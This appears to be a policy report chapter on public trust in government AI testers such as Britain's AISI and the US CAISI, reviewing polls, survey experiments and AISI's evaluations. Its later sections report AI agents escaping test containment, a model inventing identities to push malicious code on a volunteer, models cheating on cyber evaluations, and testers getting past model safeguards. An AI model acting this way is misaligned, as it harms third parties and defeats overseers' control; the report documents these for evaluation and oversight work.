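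For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The survey took place in March and April 2025, through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. People could choose one answer from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a multinational partnership and a public-private partnership. The most common choice was "none of the above". Among those who chose a form of governance, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

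This is weak evidence against government testing, because managing and operating an AI system means running it rather than testing it. Someone who wouldn't want the government to run an airline may still want it to inspect the aircraft. Besides, a public-private partnership includes the government, and the multinational bodies that Sargent and colleagues had in mind would bring several governments together. People who chose a partnership wanted the state to share the task, and its share could be large.

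Sargent and colleagues also found that support for both the US government and a multinational partnership rose with people's interest in oversight, more steeply for the partnership. Respondents rated, out of ten, how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable systems. Among people alike in age, sex, income and views on competition with China, each extra point was associated with about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

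In 2018, Americans had more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government to manage AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults from June of that year. Each person rated their confidence in five bodies, drawn at random from a list of 15, to manage AI in the public's best interests. Of those who rated tech companies, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 26% for the federal government. By late 2025, in Anthropic's survey, the government was slightly ahead of AI companies. The questions differ too much to read a trend from the exact figures, but nothing in the figures suggests that trust in the government has risen. Its lead more likely comes from a loss of trust in the industry.

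Americans in 2018 also trusted some parts of the state more than others. About half had confidence in the military to develop AI, nearly as many as had confidence in university researchers, and Zhang and Dafoe found that intelligence agencies ranked above the federal and state governments. A poll about "the government" may therefore be a poor guide to how people would receive a particular office's findings. The National Security Agency, which has a leading role in the American plans, might start with more trust than the government as a whole, or with less if controversies since 2018 have hurt it.

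### Evidence from other countries

Americans are unusually unlikely to trust their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States ranked last at 31%, just below Japan at 32%. Great Britain was fourth from last at 39%, Germany was close to the average at 49%, and Singapore ranked first at 81%.

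Britain and the United States have the most experienced government testers, but they are among the countries where people trust the government least on AI. Few respondents are likely to have had AISI or CAISI in mind, and regulating AI involves much more than testing it, so the polls don't reflect badly on either body. Still, a finding published in the government's name starts out with less credibility in these two countries than it would in Singapore. Comparisons between countries need some caution, because people in some places may be more willing to criticise their government to a pollster.

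Stanford HAI also reports a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The share who trusted the government was 13 percentage points higher than Ipsos found at about the same time with a question that used the word "responsibly". The firms' methods differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but a single figure for trust in the government could easily be off by this much.

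Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People abroad would therefore probably be more suspicious of a reassuring report from CAISI than of one from the European Commission's AI Office, although the AI Office has far less experience of testing.

### Why the results seem to conflict

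The government is well ahead in some of these polls and well behind in others, mostly because pollsters asked different questions and offered different alternatives.

| Poll | What people judged | How they could answer | Government | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests | Several answers | 48% | Independent experts, 72% |
| Anthropic | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | Several answers | 20% | Independent experts, 43% |
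| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on safety standards | One answer or "not sure" | 62% | Companies, 24% |
| Verasight | Who can better judge whether "the model" is safe | One answer or no opinion | 30% | Anthropic, 14% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Confidence in bodies to manage AI | A rating for each body | 26% | Tech companies, 41% |

In the recent polls, respondents prefer the government to companies by at least two to one when companies are the only alternative, but they prefer independent experts to the government by 23 or 24 points when experts are also an option. A choice between the government and a company mainly shows how little people trust the company. These polls therefore support the claim that a government's finding would carry more authority than a developer's, but not that it would carry more than an independent evaluator's.

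Naming a company in a poll question probably lowers its score. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that people had less confidence in each large tech company named in the survey than in "tech companies" in general. Verasight named Anthropic, and only 51% of its sample had heard of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The answers about whom to believe might have been different if the question had named a better-known company or referred to "the engineers who built the model". But unnamed companies also lost heavily in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so the name cannot explain the government's whole lead.

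The phrase "independent experts" causes a bigger problem because it describes people's skill and freedom from pressure, whereas "the government" describes an employer. An AISI scientist could fit both descriptions, and a consultant whom the developer pays might also pass as an independent expert. Calling the experts independent also assumes that they won't give in to pressure, which is the main worry about any tester. A fairer question would describe both sides in equal detail, for example as scientists at a public agency whom ministers cannot overrule and scientists at a private firm that the developer hires, but none of these pollsters asked one.

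Many people also have no view, and polls differ in whether they let people say so. The 89% support for independent review in Verasight's survey comes from a question whose reported answers are all for or against. On the question about Anthropic, the same people could say they didn't know enough, and 56% did. RAND's panel responded similarly when it could reject every option on the list. The near-unanimous figures are good evidence that hardly anyone objects to outside tests, but they don't show that most people have thought about who should run them.

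In Verasight's survey, 81% would let the federal government block a model "if it is found to pose a risk", but only 30% trusted the government over Anthropic to judge a model. These views can both hold because the first question doesn't specify who would find the risk. Someone could want outside experts to test a model and the government to act on the results. That arrangement would fit most of these polls quite well, but pollsters didn't ask respondents about it as a whole, so its popularity is unknown.

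### Party and the president in office

American views on AI oversight differ little by party, at least when questions are general. Verasight found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say over companies. Support for independent review was 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans. The gap was wider in Anthropic's survey, where 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

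The question about Anthropic and the government divided people more. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Overall, 30% trusted the government more, so the share among everyone else must have been lower than that. Republicans may have had more faith in the government because their party held the presidency, or they may have disliked Anthropic because it was in open conflict with a president they supported. One survey can't separate these explanations.

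If the first is correct, trust in government findings would shift from Republicans to Democrats if a Democrat became president. The polls can't test this directly, because no pollster asked Americans the same question under presidents of both parties. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed people during President Trump's first term, Deltapoll during President Biden's, and the others during Trump's second. About half of Democrats would give the final say to a government they hadn't voted for, which is encouraging for government testers, but they may have been thinking of governments in general.

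Support in each party also varied with how the task was described. The AI Policy Institute found that "government-led" standards appealed to 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, while national-security testing appealed to 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so gaps of this size could be partly or wholly due to chance. If they are real, a government that presents its tester as a security body would gain some Republicans and lose some Democrats. This is relevant to AISI's change of name and the NSA's growing role.

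By October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC had found that 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). This disapproval could spread to CAISI because it sits in a department whose head the president appoints.

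Even if scientists outside government, such as those at universities, tested AI, public trust in the tests might still split along party lines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

### What polls cannot show

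People who tell pollsters that they trust independent experts to test AI have not yet read a report from those experts. When they see a real warning, they may pay more attention to how alarming it is, or to which news outlet reports it, than to who ran the tests. Only randomised experiments that show people the same finding attributed to different testers can isolate the effect of the tester's name.

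None of the questions described here asked people about AISI's or CAISI's work, and most of the public has probably never heard of either. The answers therefore depend on general feelings about governments, companies and experts, which a tester can do little to change, and they don't show whether a tester is trustworthy.

Polls of the general public may also cover the wrong people. For example, the people who run hospital networks would have to act on a warning about cyberattacks. They are a small group with technical knowledge and their own sources of advice, and a national sample of one or two thousand people includes hardly any of them.

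## Experiments on whether the tester's identity changes belief

An experiment could isolate the effect of the tester's name by showing randomly assigned groups the same finding under different names. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, including how much they trusted the government beforehand.

Experiments on who should write the rules for AI, who should certify it and who should audit elections come fairly close to this design. But none of them attributed a finding about a frontier model to different testers, so they test the argument from authority only by analogy.

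### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options that each have several features, and a computer sets every feature at random. A researcher interested in AI testers might show someone these two reports and ask which one they would rather rely on:

| Feature | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Government agency | Private firm |
| Length of testing | Two weeks | Six weeks |
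| Publication | Summary only | Full report |

We can learn little from a single choice, because someone who picks report B may like private firms, long tests or full publication. But over thousands of choices, government reports will have long tests and full publication about as often as private ones do. If people chose 55% of the government reports they saw and 45% of the private ones, the 10-point gap must be due to the tester, apart from chance.

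That gap shows how much the tester matters to people who see both testers side by side. People who read about an AI test in the news usually see a report from only one tester, and may not notice who that tester is.

### Government against industry

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people want governments or companies to regulate AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in aim (people's safety or technological innovation), level (national or international) and who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms).

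People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but government proposals only about three points more often than company ones. Both gaps understate the preferences a little, because the two proposals matched on the feature in question in about 43% of pairs. When the proposals differed on that feature, the gaps imply that people chose government over companies about 53% of the time and safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

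The government's lead is much narrower here than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which asked about government-led versus company-led standards in isolation. People may want the government in charge largely because they expect it to put safety first. When a proposal already states its aim, they learn less from knowing who wrote it. Similarly, knowing that the government ran a test might matter most to readers who know nothing else about the test.

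The preference also varied between countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured the government, Brazilians slightly favoured companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the Brazilian and South African results to earlier research in which people turned to private bodies where the state was poorly equipped to govern complex technology. If they are right, public acceptance of a government tester depends partly on whether people think it can do the work. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference on workplace AI but clearly favoured the government on policing and warfare, which are closer to the security risks that government testers examine.

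The preference for government was about four points stronger in the second set of proposals that people saw than in the first, and about three points stronger in the third. If the preference averaged about three points over all three sets, it was probably one point or less in the first. People may have needed practice before they paid attention to a proposal's author, and newspaper readers get no such practice. General inattention is a less likely explanation for the small effect, because the results barely changed when the researchers left out the roughly 39% of participants who failed a demanding attention check.

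People in this experiment judged who should write the rules, not who should test the models, and the only alternative to the government was the industry. The results therefore give modest support to the claim that public authority counts for more than a company's. The experiment did not compare the government with universities or nonprofits, the comparisons in which the polls were least favourable to the government.

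### Government against other outsiders

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch compared four possible certifiers of AI by assigning each of 404 British adults to one of them. The participants watched a short video about AI and read that their certifier would test AI systems against international standards for fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would approve of that certifier being responsible for eight uses of AI, such as reading medical scans, allocating social housing and setting insurance prices.

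| Certifier | Participants | Mean approval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| Nongovernmental organisation (NGO) | 102 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 100 | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company's own declaration | 102 | 4.17 | 1.76 |

The government's lead over the two commercial options was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Its lead over the NGO was not significant, but with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The data are compatible with anything from practically no gap to a government lead of about 0.7 points. People also disagreed less about the government than about the commercial options (the standard deviation was smaller).

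This is a better result for the government than Gallup's American poll would suggest, since independent experts were well ahead of it there. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain as a hard case because they identified it as the European country with the lowest trust in government. The government may have done better because they compared it with an "NGO" rather than the more flattering "independent experts", but other differences between the countries and the questions could also explain the result.

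The near tie between the commercial third party and the company's own declaration is harder to explain. Participants apparently gave the third party no credit for being outside the company. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have assumed that a company making such a declaration had serious internal controls. In another survey experiment, with 3,002 people, firms gained from auditing their own AI but gained more from an external audit.

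The two results may differ because of how the researchers presented the choice. The larger experiment used a conjoint design, which lets people compare options, whereas each of the British participants rated a single certifier. In an earlier pilot for the British experiment, 302 people each rated all the certifiers, and the differences between certifiers were larger, which fits this explanation. But the pilot also used a less balanced sample and named real organisations as examples, which may also explain the larger differences. If people care about the tester mainly when they can compare it with another, coming from a government would add most to a report's credibility when a developer has published a conflicting one.

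The government had a significant lead over the commercial options in tests on health and public safety, but not in tests on finance or on social housing and pensions. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people associate the British government with regulating health and safety and therefore credit it with expertise there. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are familiar concerns of the state, so a government tester might have the same advantage in those fields, but it might not when testing models for political bias, for example.

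Approval of a certifier is closer to perceived legitimacy than to credibility. Someone may think certifying medical software is the government's job and still doubt that the government does it well. The participants never saw a certificate or a test result, so the experiment can't show whether they would have believed one.

### The effect of a certification label

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested whether a certification label affects trust in AI at all. In three experiments, people trusted AI systems more and were more inclined to use them when the systems carried a simple "trustworthy AI" label. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect. The labels worked mainly by making people think the system was competent and reliable, and they worked whether the stakes were high or low.

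The researchers varied the label rather than the certifier, so the results don't show whether a government's label would do better than a private one. Their first experiment was also small, with 128 participants recruited through social media and direct messages, most of whom lived in Germany. Still, the results fit Onora O'Neill's worry about institutions that seek trust without giving evidence that they deserve it. If a label makes people trust a system when they cannot check the work behind it, a careless certifier could benefit as much as a careful one.

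People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less. If a favourable government report worked like a label, it could damage the reputation of an equally safe model that no government had tested. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate with AISI and CAISI, which test models only when developers let them. But AISI doesn't pass or fail models, so its reports may not work that way.

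### What election audits suggest

An audit of an American election resembles an AI test in that ordinary people hear the result but can't repeat the work. Auditors recount a sample of ballots and compare their totals with the original count. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) used a YouGov sample of 2,000 Americans to study which features of an audit make people trust an election.

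In the conjoint experiment, people read about two counties and chose the one whose election results they had more confidence in. Each person made three such choices. The counties' audits differed in the share of ballots checked (1%, 5% or 10%), the gap between the new count and the old one (0, 10 or 100 ballots), and who received the results (the public, the media or nobody outside). The auditor was a local administrator, a state administrator or an outside contractor. The office at stake and the winner's party also varied.

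Publishing the audit results had the largest effect on confidence. People had the most confidence in counties that posted the results publicly and the least in those that kept them secret. Checking more ballots and using an outside contractor also raised confidence, while using state or local administrators had no clear effect. The size of the discrepancy made no consistent difference.

The preference for contractors over election administrators is good evidence that a tester's separation from the people under examination matters, but poor evidence that private ownership does. Election administrators who audit an election are checking the work of their own profession, and often of their own office. In this respect they are more like an AI developer than like AISI. The experiment had no public outsider, such as a court or a national audit office, so people who wanted an outsider had to choose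 a contractor.

The average effect also hid a split between the parties. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, whereas Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to two disputed reviews of the 2020 presidential election. In Wisconsin, a Republican legislative leader hired a former judge to run the review, and in Arizona, the Republican-controlled legislature hired a cybersecurity company called Cyber Ninjas. Democrats attacked the Arizona review as partisan, and people also argued over the Wisconsin one along party lines. If the researchers are right, two episodes were enough to associate a neutral phrase like "outside contractor" with a party. A government AI tester could become associated with a party just as quickly, for instance if a president used its findings against a company he disliked.

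Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters more to voters than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. Loffredo lists a later version of the paper, *Trust in the Count*, as forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, with the same main conclusion. The finding would be encouraging for well-run government testers, because an agency can control its procedures better than its results.

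However, the findings in the conjoint experiment hardly varied. The discrepancy was never more than 100 ballots, partly because the researchers did not want to mislead people into thinking that American elections were badly inaccurate. AI tests can produce much more varied findings, from no sign of danger to evidence that a model could help a criminal shut down a hospital. Readers would probably care more about what a test found than about who ran it or how.

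A separate experiment in the same survey suggests that admitting small errors does not reduce confidence in an election. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential election. Some people also read that audits had not changed the outcome, which by itself had no measurable effect on their confidence. Others read, in addition, that one state had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count. Compared with people who read nothing about audits, this last group was slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won, but not significantly more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, so the increase may not be real.

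The result on publication has the clearest practical use for government AI testers, because a government can decide to publish but can't easily change how people feel about it. There may be good security reasons for the secrecy in the American testing plans, but if Americans react to AI tests as they did to election audits, secrecy will lower belief in the tests by more than the government's name can raise it.

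### From stated belief to action

All these experiments rely on what people say about imaginary or simplified cases. They measure which proposal people prefer, whether they approve of a certifier, how confident they are in a county, or whether they intend to use a product, and participants face no consequences for their answers. In contrast, a hospital's security manager who receives a warning from AISI may have to shut down a booking system for a night to repair it. The manager might trust AISI and still wait, or doubt the warning and act anyway because ignoring it would look negligent.

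The participants were also mostly lay people. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred government to company authority more strongly than others did. This is mildly encouraging, since people who act on official warnings often belong to that group. But few of them are security specialists. The tester's name might matter less to specialists because they could examine the methods themselves, or more because they know which testers have done good work before.

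The audits in the election experiments reported reassuring results, as certification does. Warnings may work differently, because a developer that calls its own model dangerous is speaking against its interest, and readers may believe it more readily than they would a government. Naming the government as the tester could therefore make good news about a model much more believable but add very little to bad news. This would weaken the argument from authority, which matters most for warnings.

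A direct test would need a real finding and a real decision. Suppose AISI, a university group, a commercial firm and a developer all confirmed that a model could exploit a flaw in hospital software. Each hospital could then receive the warning from only one of them, chosen at random, and researchers could compare how many hospitals warned by each tester fixed the flaw within a week. Nobody would have to deceive the hospitals, because every tester would have confirmed the finding.

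Such a trial could detect only fairly large effects. If about half the hospitals acted, researchers would need roughly 400 hospitals per tester to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two testers. They would need more than 4,000 per tester to detect a three-point difference, which is about the size of the government's advantage in the seven-country experiment.

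## Whether government testers have been competent

Critics of government testing doubt that a state can employ people good enough to do it. Governments pay less than developers and hire more slowly, so their testers may know less than the engineers whose work they examine. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

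A poor test could also do more harm than no test, because people may relax when they hear that the government has examined a model. Even a good test shouldn't reassure them much. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes a study by the institute, an independent British research body, which reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, evaluators, academics and civil-society groups. The study found that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own whether a product is safe.

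### When a weak test is worse than none

To see when this harm occurs, suppose an unskilled tester has the same invented error rates as the conflicted tester described earlier. It reports "not found" for 120 of 200 dangerous models and 784 of 800 harmless ones. Suppose also that hospitals think a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless precaution, so they take precautions against any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

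Without a test, every model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and hospitals take precautions against all 1,000. If hospitals mistake the weak tester for a good one, they will think a model with a "not found" report has only a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, and they will stop taking precautions against it.

| Test | Missed dangers | Needless precautions | Total cost, in needless precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
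| None | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Weak, and hospitals know it | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Weak, but hospitals think it is good | 120 | 16 | 1,096 |
| Good | 20 | 40 | 220 |

The weak test does harm only when hospitals overrate it. If they knew its error rates, they would estimate the remaining risk at 13.3%, keep their precautions and be no worse off than before. Hospitals are more likely to overrate a test with a government's name on it, especially if the testers don't explain how thorough they were. All of the harm comes from reassuring reports, because this tester rarely raises an alarm and is usually right when it does.

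### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so the pay has not kept experienced people away. But some employees described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave and that the institute will have to keep replacing them.

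On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. If the government spread this over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by £40 million, or about 60%.

Press reports give different figures for CAISI's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the funding of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 and says that AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure is higher because it adds half of a $10 million loan, which a federal technology fund is paying out over two years, to the $10 million that Congress appropriated.

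At the exchange rate in the New York Times article, £66 million is about $88 million. That is 5.9 times the larger American figure, as Transformer says, and 8.8 times the smaller one, slightly more than the Associated Press's ratio implies. The New York Times makes the gap look far wider by comparing CAISI's $10 million for one year with £360 million for AISI. But the £360 million can't be an annual budget, because it would fund AISI for more than five years at its current rate.

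Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that comparison counts only AISI's technical staff, CAISI has about 30 people. A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, which is still less than a quarter of what AISI gets now.

A small budget limits the tests themselves. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models process a great deal of text before their hacking skills become apparent, which costs money. A tester with less money is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability, even if its staff are just as good.

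CAISI's staff seem to be good. According to Transformer, they are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also has relevant experience. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) notes that since 2017 NIST has tested face-recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. This is a much narrower task than testing a frontier model, but it shows that NIST can run public tests that companies choose to enter.

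Keeping good people may be harder. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left CAISI and that the head of NIST was also running the center because it had no permanent leader. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move another three senior officials out. AISI has had an interim director since September 2025, but it has lost leaders far more slowly.

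### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the company feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

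The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

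Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. But AISI's main claim was that the model could carry out such an attack from start to finish, and a single success is enough to show that.

Failures are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came first, so AISI warned readers not to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control equipment. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to spend more might have got further.

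The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The report is careful and gives readers most of what they need to judge how strong its evidence is.

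Security experts cited the findings widely, according to the New York Times. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, claimed that the evaluation had also attracted interest abroad, saying in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. She had an obvious reason to praise an institute in her own department. AISI ended its report with practical advice on matters such as security updates and access controls, but it is unclear how many organisations improved their defences because of the report.

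AISI's evaluation was valuable partly because it gave evidence that did not come from Anthropic, which people suspected of exaggerating its model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records one of the sceptics' arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI later found that GPT-5.5 could also complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, which supports the sceptics' comparison of the two models but suggests that both were dangerous.

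Some readers took the report to prove more than it did. A fellow in a Google-sponsored programme, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, described it as a warning that Mythos could break into "previously secure critical infrastructure". AISI had claimed success only against weakly defended company networks, and the model had failed the industrial simulation. So people can exaggerate official warnings as well as official reassurances, even when the testers state the limits clearly.

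### Findings that developers credit

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with each major model. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

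The best evidence against the claim that government testers are outclassed is that AISI's staff found flaws in models that the developers' own engineers had already examined. Testers don't have to be better than the developer at building models, because they need to find only one route past its safeguards, while the developer has to block them all. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that an AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

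The system cards are weaker evidence against CAISI. Two cards are a small sample, developers decide which findings to mention, and CAISI may report some flaws through classified channels. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder, but that count is a poor measure of quality because evaluations vary widely in depth. It also can't be compared with CEPA's figure of more than 30 models for AISI, because a tester can evaluate the same model several times.

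CAISI's public record is thin. Brookings describes two pre-deployment evaluations that CAISI's predecessor ran jointly with AISI and published in late 2024. In one, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the testers got past the model's safeguards with publicly available methods. In July 2026, AISI published another joint assessment, in which it and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. CAISI had stopped publishing its own model assessments the month before, so outsiders can't judge most of its recent work.

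AISI has been much more open about its work. Between 8 June and 26 October 2026 it published 19 blog posts, including evaluations, research findings and new testing tools, although some were only announcements. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that other governments and some leading developers use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. They led AISI at the time, so they were not neutral, but developers would have little reason to adopt a bad tool.

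### Mistakes and outdated tests

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) worst known mistake happened in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out whether people could misuse the models for attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July.

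In one case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI discovered the problem only when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

This was a serious failure, since a tester must at least be able to contain its own tests. But OpenAI's models had also escaped from a test environment that month and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, even though OpenAI has far more money than AISI. AISI's failure therefore does not show that governments are worse at containment than developers. AISI published its account within about a week, and in October it posted about its security changes and why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

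In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats reaches the goal in a way the tester didn't intend, so its score may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI deserves credit for looking for cheating and admitting it, but the finding is a reason to be somewhat more cautious about its cyber scores.

Tests also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. But once a model had completed both simulations, AISI had no harder one to find the strongest models' limits. AISI had expected this and wrote in April that it would build networks with active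 defences.

AISI's forecasts have had the same trouble. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. This problem isn't specific to governments, since all testers have to keep up with the same models. But official findings may need an expiry date, because people could still rely on them after a stronger model appears.

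### Access that others control

AISI's skilled staff can do little without a model to test, and AISI can't require developers to provide one. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung expected the government to give AISI a legal basis, which they called critical to its "power and independence". Twenty months later, AISI still depended on the companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, the group in the headline, called AISI's technical capacity world-class but wanted a regulator that could compel developers to provide access.

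Access can also be incomplete. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, but AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Those details would help a tester find out, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on questions like those in the test.

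AISI also depends on the American government. The University of Surrey notes that users in allied countries lost access without warning when a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A similar order could cut off AISI unless it exempted government testers. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee warned in July that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies. CAISI faces less risk from such orders because its own government issues them.

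### Authority without certificates

Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. They added that it can't publish all its results, because many contain sensitive material.

AISI's refusal to certify models as safe does little to weaken its warnings. AISI can warn hospitals that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it has shown the model doing so. Certifying the model as safe would require showing that the tests had missed nothing important, which AISI does not think the science can yet support. By refusing, it avoids giving the kind of reassurance that causes the harm in the hospital example. Readers also have more reason to believe its warnings when they can see that it does not claim more than it knows.

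The protection works only if people know about the refusal. A developer can truthfully write that the British government tested its model, and a hospital manager who reads this may take it for approval. The experiments on certification labels suggest that people may trust a labelled product without asking what the label means. Unpublished results create a similar risk. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it didn't test the model, found nothing, or found something too dangerous to describe. A public list of the models AISI has tested, and how thoroughly it tested each one, would help without revealing anything sensitive.

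The refusal is a bigger problem for the legitimacy argument because it leaves the developer to decide whether the remaining danger is tolerable, which is the largest value choice. AISI therefore gives public authority to findings about a model but not to the decision to release it.

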